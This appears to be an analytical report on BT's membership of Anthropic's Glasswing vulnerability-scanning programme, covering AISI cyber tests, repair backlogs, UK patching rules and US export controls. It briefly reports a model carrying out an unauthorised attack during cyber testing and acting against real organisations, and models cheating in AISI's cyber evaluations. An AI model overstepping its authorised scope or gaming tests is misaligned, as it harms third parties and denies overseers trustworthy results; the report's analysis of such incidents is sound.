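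Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since released a patch, which BT can install wherever it uses wolfSSL, whether or not it belongs to Glasswing.

BT's access therefore adds least for popular components, which Anthropic and others are likely to scan anyway. It could add more for specialised telecoms software that fewer people examine. The Singapore study, for example, found 84 previously unreported flaws in mobile cores. Lin also thinks many commercial cores may contain open-source code, in which case a flaw found in that code could point to one in a supplier's product. However, finding a flaw does not ensure a repair, and three of the seven projects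 had released no fixes by August.

### Configuration and old equipment

Some vulnerabilities come from configuration mistakes rather than flaws in code. An engineer may leave a management page open to the internet or give a cloud system more access than it needs. Only the operator can find most of these mistakes.

BT could gain a lot from looking for ways an attacker could reach its core network's internal links. The attacks in the Singapore study work only if the attacker can reach those links. Misconfigured cloud systems can expose them, and on five of the seven cores studied, an ordinary phone with a valid SIM card could get messages through to them. If BT found and closed such routes, it would be safer from flaws in suppliers' software that it cannot repair itself. AI models can probably help with the search. In a case study AISI published in July, its engineers used the most advanced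 models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

Testing a live network with a powerful AI agent carries risks. In October AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, a model Anthropic released to trusted users in June, had carried out an unauthorised attack during cyber testing. AISI's earlier report on the incident said that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. An operator would be wise to let the model work on a copy of a system wherever possible, although a copy may not contain every mistake in the original.

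Old equipment is a harder problem. The GSMA says that when suppliers no longer update a system, operators often have to add other protections around it or move its work to a newer system. Even where a patch exists, installing it may mean taking part of the network offline. Mythos Preview could show BT which old systems most urgently need isolating. Anthropic also suggests using it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors, but BT could do that only with code it controls.

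### AISI's tests of the model

The most detailed independent evidence about Mythos Preview comes from AISI, which tested how well it could attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model had to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

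The harder test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". The attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more.

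The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks. It had no staff defending it and no security software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

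Mythos Preview failed another simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers that an attacker had to get past first. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in the same round, so Willison's comparison was fair for the original Mythos Preview but somewhat less so for the newer version.

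Small differences between these scores may not mean much. Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The results are hard to apply to BT. BT presumably has better defences than the simulated company, so the results do not show that an attacker with Mythos Preview could take over its network. The absence of simulated defenders matters less if BT uses the model to look for its own flaws, because BT can give it the source code and tell security staff to expect the test. But neither simulation modelled a telecoms network, and searching a large codebase is a different task from breaking into a small company.

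### What members have found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the top two severity levels. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check most of these findings, because members keep the details private until users have had time to install patches. Anthropic has published more about its scan of open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but agreed that the flaw was high or critical for only 1,094 (62.4%).

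The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated the severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 findings had been similarly checked. If none had, and the partners' code resembled the open-source projects, the number of serious flaws would be nearer 6,000, which is still a lot for a programme less than two months old.

Cloudflare is probably the closest comparison to BT among members with published results, because it runs a large network and writes much of the software for it. It found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its engineers thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

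While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, some up to 20 years old. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may have come from changes in Mozilla's methods, because its work with Opus 4.6 began as small experiments aimed at one kind of flaw, and it expanded the search later. Some of the flaws were also of little use to an attacker unless combined with others.

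Mozilla also found evidence that one of its defences worked. After some years of clever attacks on one part of Firefox, it had changed the design instead of fixing the flaws one at a time. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that when Mozilla's engineers read the records of the AI's work, they saw the new design defeat many attempts at the same kind of attack. For BT, such evidence could be nearly as useful as a list of flaws, particularly for equipment it cannot patch.

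These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos was mostly marketing, but they do not refute Stenberg's narrower claim. He compared several AI tools on one program that his team knew well, whereas most members reported how much Mythos Preview found without saying what another current model would have found in the same code. Mozilla came closer to a fair comparison, but it changed too many things at once.

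Totals can also mislead because flaws differ so much in importance. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that most of the problems another scanning scheme had reported in curl were theoretical ones that no user had ever run into. They were so trivial that he was thinking of leaving the scheme if such reports continued.

### What telecoms companies have published

Neither Verizon nor SK Telecom has published any findings from Mythos Preview. Dan Schulman said Verizon's months of testing the model were meant "to determine its benefits to our network", according to TelecomTV. That suggests Verizon had not yet reached a conclusion. He also said the company was well placed to share what it learned with other industries. SK Telecom said it was testing under strict rules, according to Digital Today, but it lost access before it had time to learn much.

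Other operators have talked about the risks without claiming to have used the model. Jatin's *Indian telcos assess risks posed by Claude Mythos* reported that Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea were assessing what the model could mean for them. John Saw, T-Mobile's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company was spending more on monitoring and working with suppliers to close security holes quickly.

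There is good evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws in browsers, web infrastructure and open-source software, but there is no published result from a telecoms network. The Singapore study partly fills this gap by showing that AI can find serious flaws in the kind of software that runs mobile networks, though with a different AI system and mostly in code that anyone can read.

### What later models have changed

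By May, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard tests every time it tried. Each would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI said tasks like these could no longer show the limits of the newest models.

Two OpenAI models have now broken into AISI's better defended test network, so it is no longer safe to assume that ordinary defences will stop the best AI models. That result was not for Mythos Preview, but BT needs to prepare for the strongest model an attacker might use.

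The spread of similar models supports the sceptics' claim that Mythos Preview is not unique, but that matters less to BT now that it can use newer models through Glasswing. The newer models may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so BT would have reason to scan the same code again. Stenberg wants to do this with curl, scanning it repeatedly with Mythos and other models until they find nothing new.

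Better models help less with BT's limited access to its suppliers' code. They may get better at testing finished products, so BT could learn more about suppliers' equipment without the source code. But BT would still need the suppliers to repair the flaws.

### What BT would need to publish

The most useful thing BT could publish is a comparison of its Glasswing model with a good model on general sale. It could scan the same code with both, spend the same amount on each, and have the same engineers check the findings. If the Glasswing model found many serious flaws that the other missed, membership would clearly have added something. If the findings were nearly the same, Stenberg's view of curl would also apply to BT.

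BT would also need to say how many of the confirmed flaws were in each of four places: its own software, suppliers' equipment, open-source components and configuration. A large number in suppliers' equipment would show that the model can find flaws in more of a telecoms network than the sceptics expect. BT could give these totals without describing any flaw, much as Anthropic did for Cloudflare and the UK Government did for its nine public bodies. A single large total would be much weaker evidence, because BT could probably get one by scanning its older code for the first time with almost any modern model.

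## Whether BT can repair flaws as fast as they are found

Finding serious flaws won't make BT safer until someone repairs them. Some critics of Glasswing think the programme falls short here. They argue, and Anthropic largely agrees, that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but that repairing them still takes people, and there are too few of them.

### Why repair may now be the limit

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that progress in software security now depends less on finding flaws than on checking, reporting and patching them. Several open-source maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. A high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

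Companies have a similar problem. Echo, which sells software supply chain security, surveyed more than 80 senior American security leaders in July. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 37% said the biggest barrier to improvement was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could repair. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

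BT would gain little from Mythos Preview if its repair teams already had a long backlog of serious flaws, and it has not said whether they do. A company that knows of 500 serious flaws and can repair 20 a week, for example, already has 25 weeks of work. If a better scanner finds another 500, the company will still repair only 20 next week, or fewer if its engineers have to stop and check the new reports.

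### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose the model reports that an outsider can log in without a password to the software BT uses to manage a group of routers. BT first has to confirm the flaw, ideally by reproducing the login on a copy of the system. This step falls behind when reports arrive faster than engineers can check them. Anthropic (2026), which pays six outside firms to check its findings in open-source software, calls human review the "rate limiting step". It says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report.

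BT then has to rank the flaw against everything else waiting for repair, which depends on who can reach the login page. The repair is urgent if the page is open to the internet, but it can probably wait if only a few engineers can reach the page from a protected network. Scanning the code may not reveal who has access, so someone who knows the network has to find out, and that person may be busy.

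BT's engineers can patch a flaw themselves if BT wrote the software. If a supplier wrote it, BT usually has to report the flaw and wait for a fix, because the supplier holds the code. Some suppliers are getting faster. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Oracle, a large business software company, had moved to a monthly cycle for critical security patches, though a month is still a long time to leave a router exposed to attackers.

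BT must also test the patch, because a bad one could cut off customers before any attacker does. Ofcom received 616 reports of non-malicious failures in the year to September 2025, and only nine of cyber security incidents. Most of the 616 were caused by third-party failures or by system failures, a category that includes faulty network changes. Ofcom did not say how many involved security patches, and it is examining whether the low number of cyber reports reflects the true number of incidents. Still, the figures help explain why network engineers are cautious about changes.

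Once the patch passes its tests, it may have to wait for a maintenance window, which is a planned period, often at night, when engineers can interrupt a service. Many other changes may be waiting for the same window. ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos*, based on a webinar by the security company Sophos, recommends running equipment in groups, so that engineers can update one machine while the others carry its traffic. That shortens the wait, but BT would have to pay for spare equipment.

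Deployment can take several rounds if the same software runs in many places, because it is sensible to update a few routers and watch them before updating the rest. Deployment stalls if BT does not know where all the copies are. Ofcom found that providers were generally keeping track of equipment near the end of its life, and that the 2021 Act had made many of them better at it. It also found that around half of the top-tier providers regularly tested whether they could restore their backups, which matters if an update goes wrong.

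Finally, BT needs to check that the repair worked. If Mythos Preview produced a working exploit, engineers can rerun it to see whether it still works. They also need to look for routers that the update missed, because even one could let an attacker in while BT's records show the flaw as fixed.

Until the routers are patched, BT could block outside access to the login page, require a second proof of identity, or separate the routers from other systems to limit how far an intruder could get. It could also watch for attempts to use the flaw. Anthropic recommends measures like these because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. But if BT isolates a management system too strictly, its own engineers may struggle to reach the routers during an outage.

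### UK deadlines and exceptions

The main patching rule for telecoms is regulation 12 of the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022. When a supplier releases a patch, the provider must take appropriate and proportionate measures to install it within a period that suits the severity of the risk. If the provider thinks it appropriate to take more than 14 days from when the patch becomes available, people at a suitable level of its governance must make that decision and record it in writing.

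The rule therefore gives BT some freedom to wait for a maintenance window or finish its tests, but BT is responsible for the delay because Ofcom could ask to see the written decision. Even 14 days might be too long for a serious flaw that outsiders can reach, since the basic test is whether the period suits the risk.

If the supplier has no patch, the 14-day period does not begin, but BT would still have its general duty to reduce the risk. It would need to protect the equipment in another way or replace it. Regulation 12 also requires providers to identify when they need a security update or an equipment upgrade, and to carry it out within an appropriate period.

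Ofcom says the telecoms security rules place no obligations on suppliers as such. Providers have to manage their suppliers, mainly through contracts. Almost a quarter of the measures in the government's Code of Practice concern supply chain risks, including testing equipment before a provider agrees to buy it. BT has the most power to demand quick patches before it commits to buying. But more than half of the top-tier providers appeared to find meaningful testing at that stage uneconomic or impractical. Most did at least some testing after awarding the contract, when it would be harder to walk away. Ofcom did not name the providers.

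### How quickly attackers can use a flaw

Fourteen days looks slow compared with some attackers. When BT launched a security service with Microsoft this autumn, it cited Microsoft's finding that the average time between discovering a flaw and turning it into something an attacker can use had fallen to well below 24 hours, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… BT & Microsoft, Meo & Nokia, Charter*. The figure is plausible, although both companies were selling protection against such attacks. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, into an exploit giving full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000.

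ITPro says Mythos can analyse a newly released patch, work out which flaw it fixes and develop a way to attack machines that haven't installed it. So the most dangerous period for BT may begin when its supplier publishes a patch. This supports the advice from the NCSC's Peter Haigh to patch within hours, although few telecoms networks could safely do that for every update.

An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach the vulnerable system, and BT may have blocked access to it. The speed at which attackers develop exploits makes temporary protections more important, because BT can often put them in place before a patch is ready.

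### The published backlog

BT has published no figures for its own backlog. The best public figures come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software, and trade reports have muddled one of them. ITPro wrote that Mythos had found 23,000 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and that people had reviewed about 1,900 of those 6,202 in seven weeks.

Anthropic's report of 22 May confirms the first two figures but not the third. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Help Net Security's account makes clear that the 1,900 reviewed came from all 23,019 candidates, including the less serious ones. Anthropic did not say how long the reviews took. The seven weeks ITPro gives is roughly the time since Glasswing's launch, but Anthropic had been scanning for some months.

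If we accept the seven weeks for illustration, ITPro's numbers imply about 270 reviews a week and about 16 weeks to review the rest. With the correct figure of 1,752, the rate is about 250 a week, and the remaining 4,450 would take nearly 18 weeks even if the model found nothing new. This estimate covers only the checking of flaws in open-source software. It doesn't include time for repairs or measure BT's own backlog.

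In practice the model kept finding more flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quoted the number of reports and patches when Anthropic's public dashboard first appeared. The table compares those May figures with the latest ones, for flaws of every severity.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
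|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the firms reviewed about 190 findings a week, while Anthropic's models added about 640. The backlog of findings that no outside firm had reviewed grew from about 21,000 to almost 32,000. At 190 a week, the firms would need about three years to review them all. Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request, but this leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

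The repair figures are a little more encouraging. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws reported to them by May and about 12% by November. Anthropic said the May figure was low partly because many reports were recent, and that it probably missed some repairs because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, found it strange in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

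Glasswing members repairing their own products are a closer comparison to BT. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported in October that members and Anthropic had found about 135,000 verified flaws and released more than 9,300 patches. That is one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. The true repair rate could be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws. The figures also came from only 33 organisations, but they suggest that well-funded companies have long repair queues too.

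### VulnCheck's review

The harshest assessment came from VulnCheck, an American company that sells vulnerability data. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, the researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Of 7,349 entries, he counted 217 marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Most of the rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

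Garrity called the result "a staggering failure", partly because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. But the 217 is probably too low, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws on the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger.

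The trend also looks different on the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard total had therefore risen by 208 and the ledger total by 15, so repairs were slow but had not stopped. Neither count includes flaws that members such as Microsoft or Cisco found and repaired in their own products, so neither would show any repairs BT has made to its own software.

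Garrity's point about duplicates is better supported. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many findings Anthropic had reported were duplicates of its other findings, and that it stopped counting them. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will deal with it first and the time spent checking it will be wasted.

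Garrity knew of two vulnerabilities that attackers had used, about 0.5% of the 442 published ones he could attribute to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a website publishing platform, and the other was in a file-sharing server made by Rejetto. He takes this as evidence that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated.

That conclusion is too strong. Many of the flaws became public only after a patch existed, so defenders may have prevented some attacks by repairing flaws first. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed. The figure still suggests that BT could delay many repairs without much harm if it could tell which flaws can wait.

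### Whether AI can do the repairs too

Supporters of Glasswing reply that AI can also speed up repairs. Anthropic said in June that many members were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. If BT catches a flaw before installing the software, it needs no maintenance window or emergency update. Over time, preventing flaws like this might matter more than faster patching, though Anthropic gave no figures for how many members had prevented.

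Some evidence about patching comes from Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that Claude looks for the cause of a flaw, searches for the same mistake elsewhere and writes a small change with a test for the company's engineers to review. In the first three weeks after the tool launched in spring, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was faster than the open-source repairs largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

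BT would have the same advantage with software it writes. But Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many of the patches later caused problems. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) warns that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, citing the security companies 1Password and Veracode. It quotes a finding that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a risk. That figure covers AI coding in general and may not apply to small, carefully reviewed patches, but BT's engineers would still have to read and test the model's patches.

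AI also helps less with the later steps. It can write a patch in minutes, but BT would still have to wait for a safe time to install it. AI also cannot patch a supplier's product without the source code. Repairs to BT's own software will probably get much faster. Repairs to suppliers' equipment will probably get only somewhat faster, with most of that gain coming from the suppliers' own use of AI.

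### Whether BT should look for fewer flaws or rank them better

Open-source maintainers have some reason to read the backlog as a sign that more searching is wasted effort. Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl, the data-transfer program, and 34 of them were public by early November. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and not yet ruled on the other nine. According to KIberblick, curl now handles reports of low and medium severity in public because it receives so many.

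The other reading is that people need better ways to decide which flaws to fix first. The model's own ratings are not good enough for this. In September, Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Help Net Security reports that, in a smaller group of 27 published flaws, Mythos rated eight as critical, and review confirmed only one of those ratings.

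One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates tasks across computer systems. Mythos reported that an attacker could take control of other users' tasks and rated the flaw critical. The flaw was real, but the maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. BT's engineers could correct ratings for their own systems in the same way, since they know which credentials exist and who holds them.

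Ranking can make a large difference even if BT repairs no more flaws than before. Take the company with 500 serious flaws that repairs 20 a week, and suppose 40 are especially dangerous. If its engineers can identify those 40, they can repair them all in two weeks. If they work in random order, some of the 40 will probably remain for almost six months. A further search is worthwhile if it finds flaws more dangerous than those at the front of the queue, but is mostly a burden if it finds more like those at the back.

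The second reading is more convincing for BT. BT can isolate or watch a flaw it cannot yet repair, but only if it knows the flaw exists. It can also search its most exposed systems first and pause when the queue gets too long, whereas a volunteer maintainer has less control over how many reports strangers send. Even with this control, if BT finds more urgent flaws than it can repair or isolate, it needs more engineers or should search more slowly until it catches up.

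Checking findings before passing them on also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search of open-source projects, checks each finding and prepares a demonstration before sending it to maintainers. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This is a small, self-selected example, but a BT security team could do much the same before sending findings to the engineers who run each system.

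### Measures that would show BT is keeping up

The simplest measure would be how many serious flaws BT confirms each month and how many it repairs. If BT keeps confirming more flaws than it repairs, the backlog is growing. BT should count a flaw as repaired only after it has installed the patch everywhere and tested it.

BT could also publish the typical time from confirmation to repair and the age of its oldest serious flaw, because an average alone could hide a few dangerous flaws that have waited for a year. For patches from suppliers, the most useful figure would be how many took more than 14 days to install, since BT should already have a written decision for each. It could separately report how many flaws were waiting for a supplier to produce a patch, and how many of those it had isolated.

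BT would also need to report how many security updates caused an outage or had to be reversed, because speed should not reduce reliability. It could give all these figures as totals, without naming a system or helping an attacker.

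## Whether Britain can rely on a model the US government can restrict

If BT lost access to the model, any repairs it had already made would remain. But BT needs Anthropic's permission to search for more flaws with it, and Anthropic has to obey the US government. Critics of Britain's reliance on American technology think this undermines the whole arrangement, and a US order gave them an actual example four days after BT announced its membership.

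### The critics' case

They argue that a defence another government can switch off is itself a weakness. BT's security team might come to rely on Anthropic's model to search its code, plan repairs around the results and let its other methods lapse. An order from Washington could then take the model away within hours, and BT would have no say in the decision and might never learn the reason for it. Attackers would lose much less, because no US order can recall an open-weight model they have already downloaded. The order might also come during a crisis, when a government is most likely to restrict sensitive technology and hostile states have most reason to attack networks.

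The power to cut off access could matter even if the US never used it. In a trade dispute, for example, American negotiators would know that British operators depended on their goodwill. Sharinee Jagtiani, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, said in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* that businesses and public bodies now had to plan for other countries using technological dependence as a weapon.

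The critics had evidence from before June too. In January the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, warned that American authorities can demand data stored in the UK by Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, because both companies must obey US law. MPs raised similar concerns in April after the group reported that a US order could shut services down. This evidence is mostly about cloud computing, which organisations depend on constantly, so it applies less directly to a tool that looks for flaws.

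### The order of 12 June and its reversal

On 9 June, the day after BT's announcement, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way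 round some of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor.

The legal basis for the restriction was new. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export the models, and counted letting a foreigner use them over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

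British officials asked for an exemption. *UK Seeks Exemption from US Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying across the US administration but had achieved little, because officials in Washington worried about security once the technology left the country. Sir Keir Starmer, the prime minister, was due to meet President Trump at the G7 summit that week. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the summit, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from Chatham House, a London foreign affairs think tank.

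American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the letter exempted a list of named organisations, as well as the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Chatham House noted that all the organisations were American. A British employee of a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British company could not. The list showed no sign that the UK's request had any effect.

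The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. One would expect an American official to apply roughly that test, but it is little comfort to a British operator whose interests might differ.

Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was restored, but a day earlier it had said that only some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. It was still working with the US government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. A Chatham House commentary published on 2 July described those talks as ongoing. The public waited 19 days for Fable 5. British members of Glasswing, to whom Anthropic gave no date, may have waited longer for Mythos 5.

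Lifting the controls left open whether the US government had the power to impose them. It could try again with a different model or company.

### Whether BT kept Mythos Preview

BT had joined Glasswing to get access to an older model, Mythos Preview. Techzine reported that the order did not explicitly mention that model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order would affect only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If so, BT should have kept its access.

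In practice, access varied between organisations. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned within days of the order that it could no longer have access. SK Telecom had already lost access at the White House's request. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cyber security company, confirmed that they still had the model (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

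The two companies known to have kept Mythos Preview are American, and the two organisations known to have lost it or missed out are not. Constantin concluded that access depended on the export rule, not merit. This raises doubt about whether BT kept access, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic did not explain how it decided who would have access. Unlike ENISA, BT was already a member when the order came.

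Neither BT nor Anthropic has said publicly whether BT kept access to Mythos Preview in June. BT may not have started using it by then. BT listed Glasswing among its achievements in November, so it seems to have remained a member through the summer, but its access may still have been interrupted.

### The models members use now

Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview several times. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which Anthropic published in August, called Mythos 5 the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 followed, and then Mythos 5.2 in November.

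Glasswing is now part of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals who want fewer restrictions. Glasswing members are in the highest of the program's three tiers, Specialized Access, which covers testing on high-risk systems, including power grids and telecoms networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that all three tiers include "new models moving forward". BT should therefore be able to use Mythos 5.2 by now. Members did not need fresh approval for models they already used, but it is unclear whether they need it for newer ones.

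Mythos 5.2 is better and cheaper than its predecessors. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities each model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens now costs $1,200, compared with $3,750 on Mythos Preview.

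The new arrangement also gives the US government a regular part in deciding who gets access. Anthropic vets each Specialized member together with American officials, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A company they have already vetted might be safer from a sudden order. But an order like the one in June would probably affect more members now. Some kept their access then because they were using an older model that the order did not cover. It did cover Mythos 5, and members now use that model's successors.

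### How ministers and peers responded

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the order showed why Britain needed its own AI capability. "This week, the most advanced AI in the world was cut off," he said, stressing that another country had made the decision. Ingham reported that Narayan also argued Britain had not learned to take this threat to its sovereignty as seriously as other threats. Britain did lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but so did Americans. His remark does not show that British members of Glasswing lost Mythos Preview.

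In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on US companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability for Britain. Computer Weekly reported that Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not directly address national security. She said the government wanted to build strength in important parts of the AI supply chain and offer "technologies that no one else can do without".

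Lloyd was describing bargaining power rather than a British replacement for Mythos. If American companies needed something that only Britain made, the US government would have more reason to keep British users supplied. Jagtiani's "managed interdependence" is a similar idea, and she also suggested working with more suppliers and with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Both approaches would take years, and neither they nor the British government's £500 million fund for British AI developers would have helped BT in June.

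Chatham House was more concerned about unpredictability. In less than three weeks, the US government had barred foreigners, then admitted a list of Americans, then lifted the controls. An operator can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that keeps changing. The think tank argued that cutting off allies does not prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis caused by AI, and weakens the cooperation it would need.

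Anthropic may be unusually likely to face US government restrictions. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Computer Weekly reported that a federal judge ruled the Pentagon could not enforce the label. But choosing another American company would not remove the risk. OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request.

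### BT's own promises

Kirkby said in her June speech that BT would work with the government so that the UK could be "an AI maker and not just a taker", according to Computer Weekly. BT Business sells what BT calls the UK's first full suite of sovereign services, covering connectivity, voice, cloud and AI, to organisations that want to keep sensitive work in the country. BT is building the AI part with Nscale, a British data centre company, and Nvidia. The cloud service uses Rackspace Technology's UK data centres and security-cleared staff based in the UK. Assembly Research, commissioned by BT, estimated that digital sovereignty could bring the economy £18 billion in productivity benefits.

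Nvidia and Rackspace are American, so these services are not entirely free of US influence. But the US government would probably find it harder to shut down a data centre in Britain with its chips already installed than a model that Anthropic operates. BT has a commercial reason to warn customers about foreign dependence, since it sells services meant to reduce it, but the events of June made the warning somewhat more credible.

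BT is also supporting a British model. TelcoTitans' *BT gets in on sovereign frontier AI* named it as a backer of Lumen Sovereign, a project by the AI company Cosine to build and train an advanced model exclusively on UK soil. The government is providing computing power. The model was still unfinished in June, so BT could not have switched to it when the order came. To replace Mythos in BT's security work, the finished model would also have to be good at finding flaws, which is hard to promise in advance.

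BT can use the American model while backing a British one without contradicting itself. The two would conflict if BT let its own security depend on Mythos in a way it advises its customers to avoid.

### The reply to the critics

Supporters of membership answer that even a few months of access would have lasting benefits, because BT would keep the repairs it had made. A 19-day pause would not have set BT back much either. If flaws take longer to repair than to find, its engineers could have spent the pause repairing those they had already found.

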